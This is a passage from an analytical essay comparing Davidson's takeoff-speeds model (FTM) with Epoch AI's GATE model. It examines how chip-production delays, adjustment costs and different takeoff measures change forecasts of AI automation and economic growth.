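This estimate ignores two effects that work in opposite directions. Installed compute includes many older chips, so the gap in total compute would be smaller than the gap between new chips. But less compute would also mean fewer AI researchers and experiments, which would slow software progress. The estimate also assumes the published pace of improvement is that of new designs. If it is instead the pace of chips already on sale, designs are improving even faster at that time, and the delay holds back more progress.

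The delay can greatly affect how much hardware exists at full automation, even when it barely changes the date. The best chips on sale at that moment would differ by a factor of ten or more between no delay and a one-year delay. The delay therefore matters more than its ranking suggests for forecasting how many AI systems the world could run at that point.

### Davidson's own correction for lags

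Davidson expects takeoff to generally take about 30% longer than the simulations predict. The extra time accounts for factors other than slow chip production. AI developers need time to put new AI systems to work in their own research, and people whose tasks AI has taken over need time to move to other tasks. Developing AI also involves work that the model leaves out, such as gathering data.

Davidson doesn't expect large delays in using AI in chip production. Chipmakers' customers don't deal with the AI directly, so he expects less regulation and public resistance than elsewhere. This delay in adopting AI is separate from the time factories need to make chips.

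A 30% increase would raise the simulated median to 3.8 years. Davidson's median is only three years because he also adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The increase is clearer among slow takeoffs, where his 80th percentile is ten years, compared with 7.6 in the simulations.

A longer hardware delay would therefore need its own correction. The small model suggests adding about 10% if the delay increases from one year to 2.5, assuming that takeoff would otherwise last three or four years and that software accelerates. That is well within the uncertainty of the 30%, which Davidson says he judged by eye.

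Davidson also considers delays that differ between weak and strong AI. If businesses take longer to adopt weak AI than strong AI, the economic effects of the two could arrive closer together, and takeoff would look faster. He partly allows for this by reducing the distance between the milestones. The reviewer doubted that this could represent a delay, because long delays and a shorter distance may produce quite different takeoffs even if both reduce the measured time. The same problem applies to hardware lags, since reducing the distance wouldn't reproduce a late surge of new chips.

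### GATE has no published test of its lag

*GATE* suggests that users try severe adjustment costs, or a breakthrough in chip manufacturing that reduces them, but gives no results for either. No published run appears to vary the adjustment exponent or timescale while holding everything else constant. *GATE* describes the cost of expanding the compute stock as highly uncertain, and attributes the speed of automation mainly to the distance between early and full automation, the same quantity as the FTM's second parameter.

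The cost equation gives a rough idea of how large an effect such a test might show. Suppose effective compute must grow 10,000-fold and software efficiency doubles every year. Suppose also that buyers spend ten times what the existing compute stock would cost at the base price each year, which is enough to double the stock at the default settings. The growth then takes 6.6 years at the default settings, 3.6 years at the mildest settings in Epoch AI's range, and 10.6 years at the steepest.

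The true spread would probably be smaller, because GATE's planner can change its spending in response to costs. In the mildest case, the stock also grows so fast that spending would soon reach a large share of world output. Even so, the adjustment cost seems able to shift GATE's results by years, because it applies to every addition to the compute stock, whereas the FTM's delay affects only improvements in FLOP per dollar.

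Epoch AI's published tests concern economic growth. Potlogea and Ho found that world output could grow by more than 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive", required automating 50 to 70% of tasks. They attribute this rapid growth mainly to AI labour, which the economy can multiply much faster than human labour.

Making it harder for plentiful AI work to compensate for scarce human work usually failed to prevent a large acceleration in the model. Another test combined three changes: less productive research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. Growth at 40% automation fell to 12% a year, about the peak rate of East Asian economies in the twentieth century, but growth still became explosive around full automation.

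These results suggest that GATE's growth acceleration is robust to several obstacles, not including a hardware lag. Potlogea and Ho consider the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The planner's enormous investment is a more likely cause of this high prediction than an adjustment cost set too low, because the adjustment cost appeared too high in the recent AI chip boom.

Epoch AI warns that GATE's software sometimes fails to find the planner's best choices, so a surprising result from the missing test may be an error. It recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether such a result persists. It also considers GATE's numbers much less reliable than the general patterns, and presents them as consequences of the chosen assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

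### Years of takeoff and rates of growth

The FTM's 2.9 years and GATE's 23% growth are not directly comparable, because the first concerns what AI can do and the second how fast the economy grows. AI could become capable of all cognitive work while a shortage of machines, buildings and other equipment still limited output. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold.

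Different measures of takeoff speed give very different results even within one model. The *Takeoff speeds report* also proposes measuring takeoff as the time for annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. The FTM's median for that rise is nearly five years, compared with 2.9 years for the capability measure. The median is 4.3 years when the capability measure is limited to chip and software research. A change in the hardware lag could move these three medians by different amounts.

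The FTM and GATE can be roughly compared on growth in world output. Two years before full automation, the FTM's median doubling time for world output is 2.4 years, or growth of about 33% a year, which is above GATE's threshold for explosive growth. But Davidson considers the FTM's growth rates too high because the model leaves out the time businesses need to adopt AI. GATE also holds general productivity constant, apart from AI hardware and software, so the two models can produce similar growth for different reasons.

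A better comparison would use the share of tasks that AI has automated, which GATE calculates for every year. A user could measure how the time from 20% to 100% changes with the adjustment cost. The result still wouldn't be strictly comparable with Davidson's, because GATE includes physical work in its tasks and counts a task as automated once AI can do it, even if there isn't enough compute to replace everyone who does it. GATE's one-year steps would also hide changes of a few months, which is about the effect a longer delay seems to have in the FTM.

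GATE is also likely to predict poorly close to full automation, as its developers concede. Training compute is valuable in the model mainly because it raises the share of tasks that AI can do. Once that share reaches 100%, the planner stops training new AI, although in reality it would still be worth developing AI that can do more than people can. GATE is therefore a weak check on the FTM in this period, when the FTM's hardware research is fastest and a production delay holds back the most improvement.
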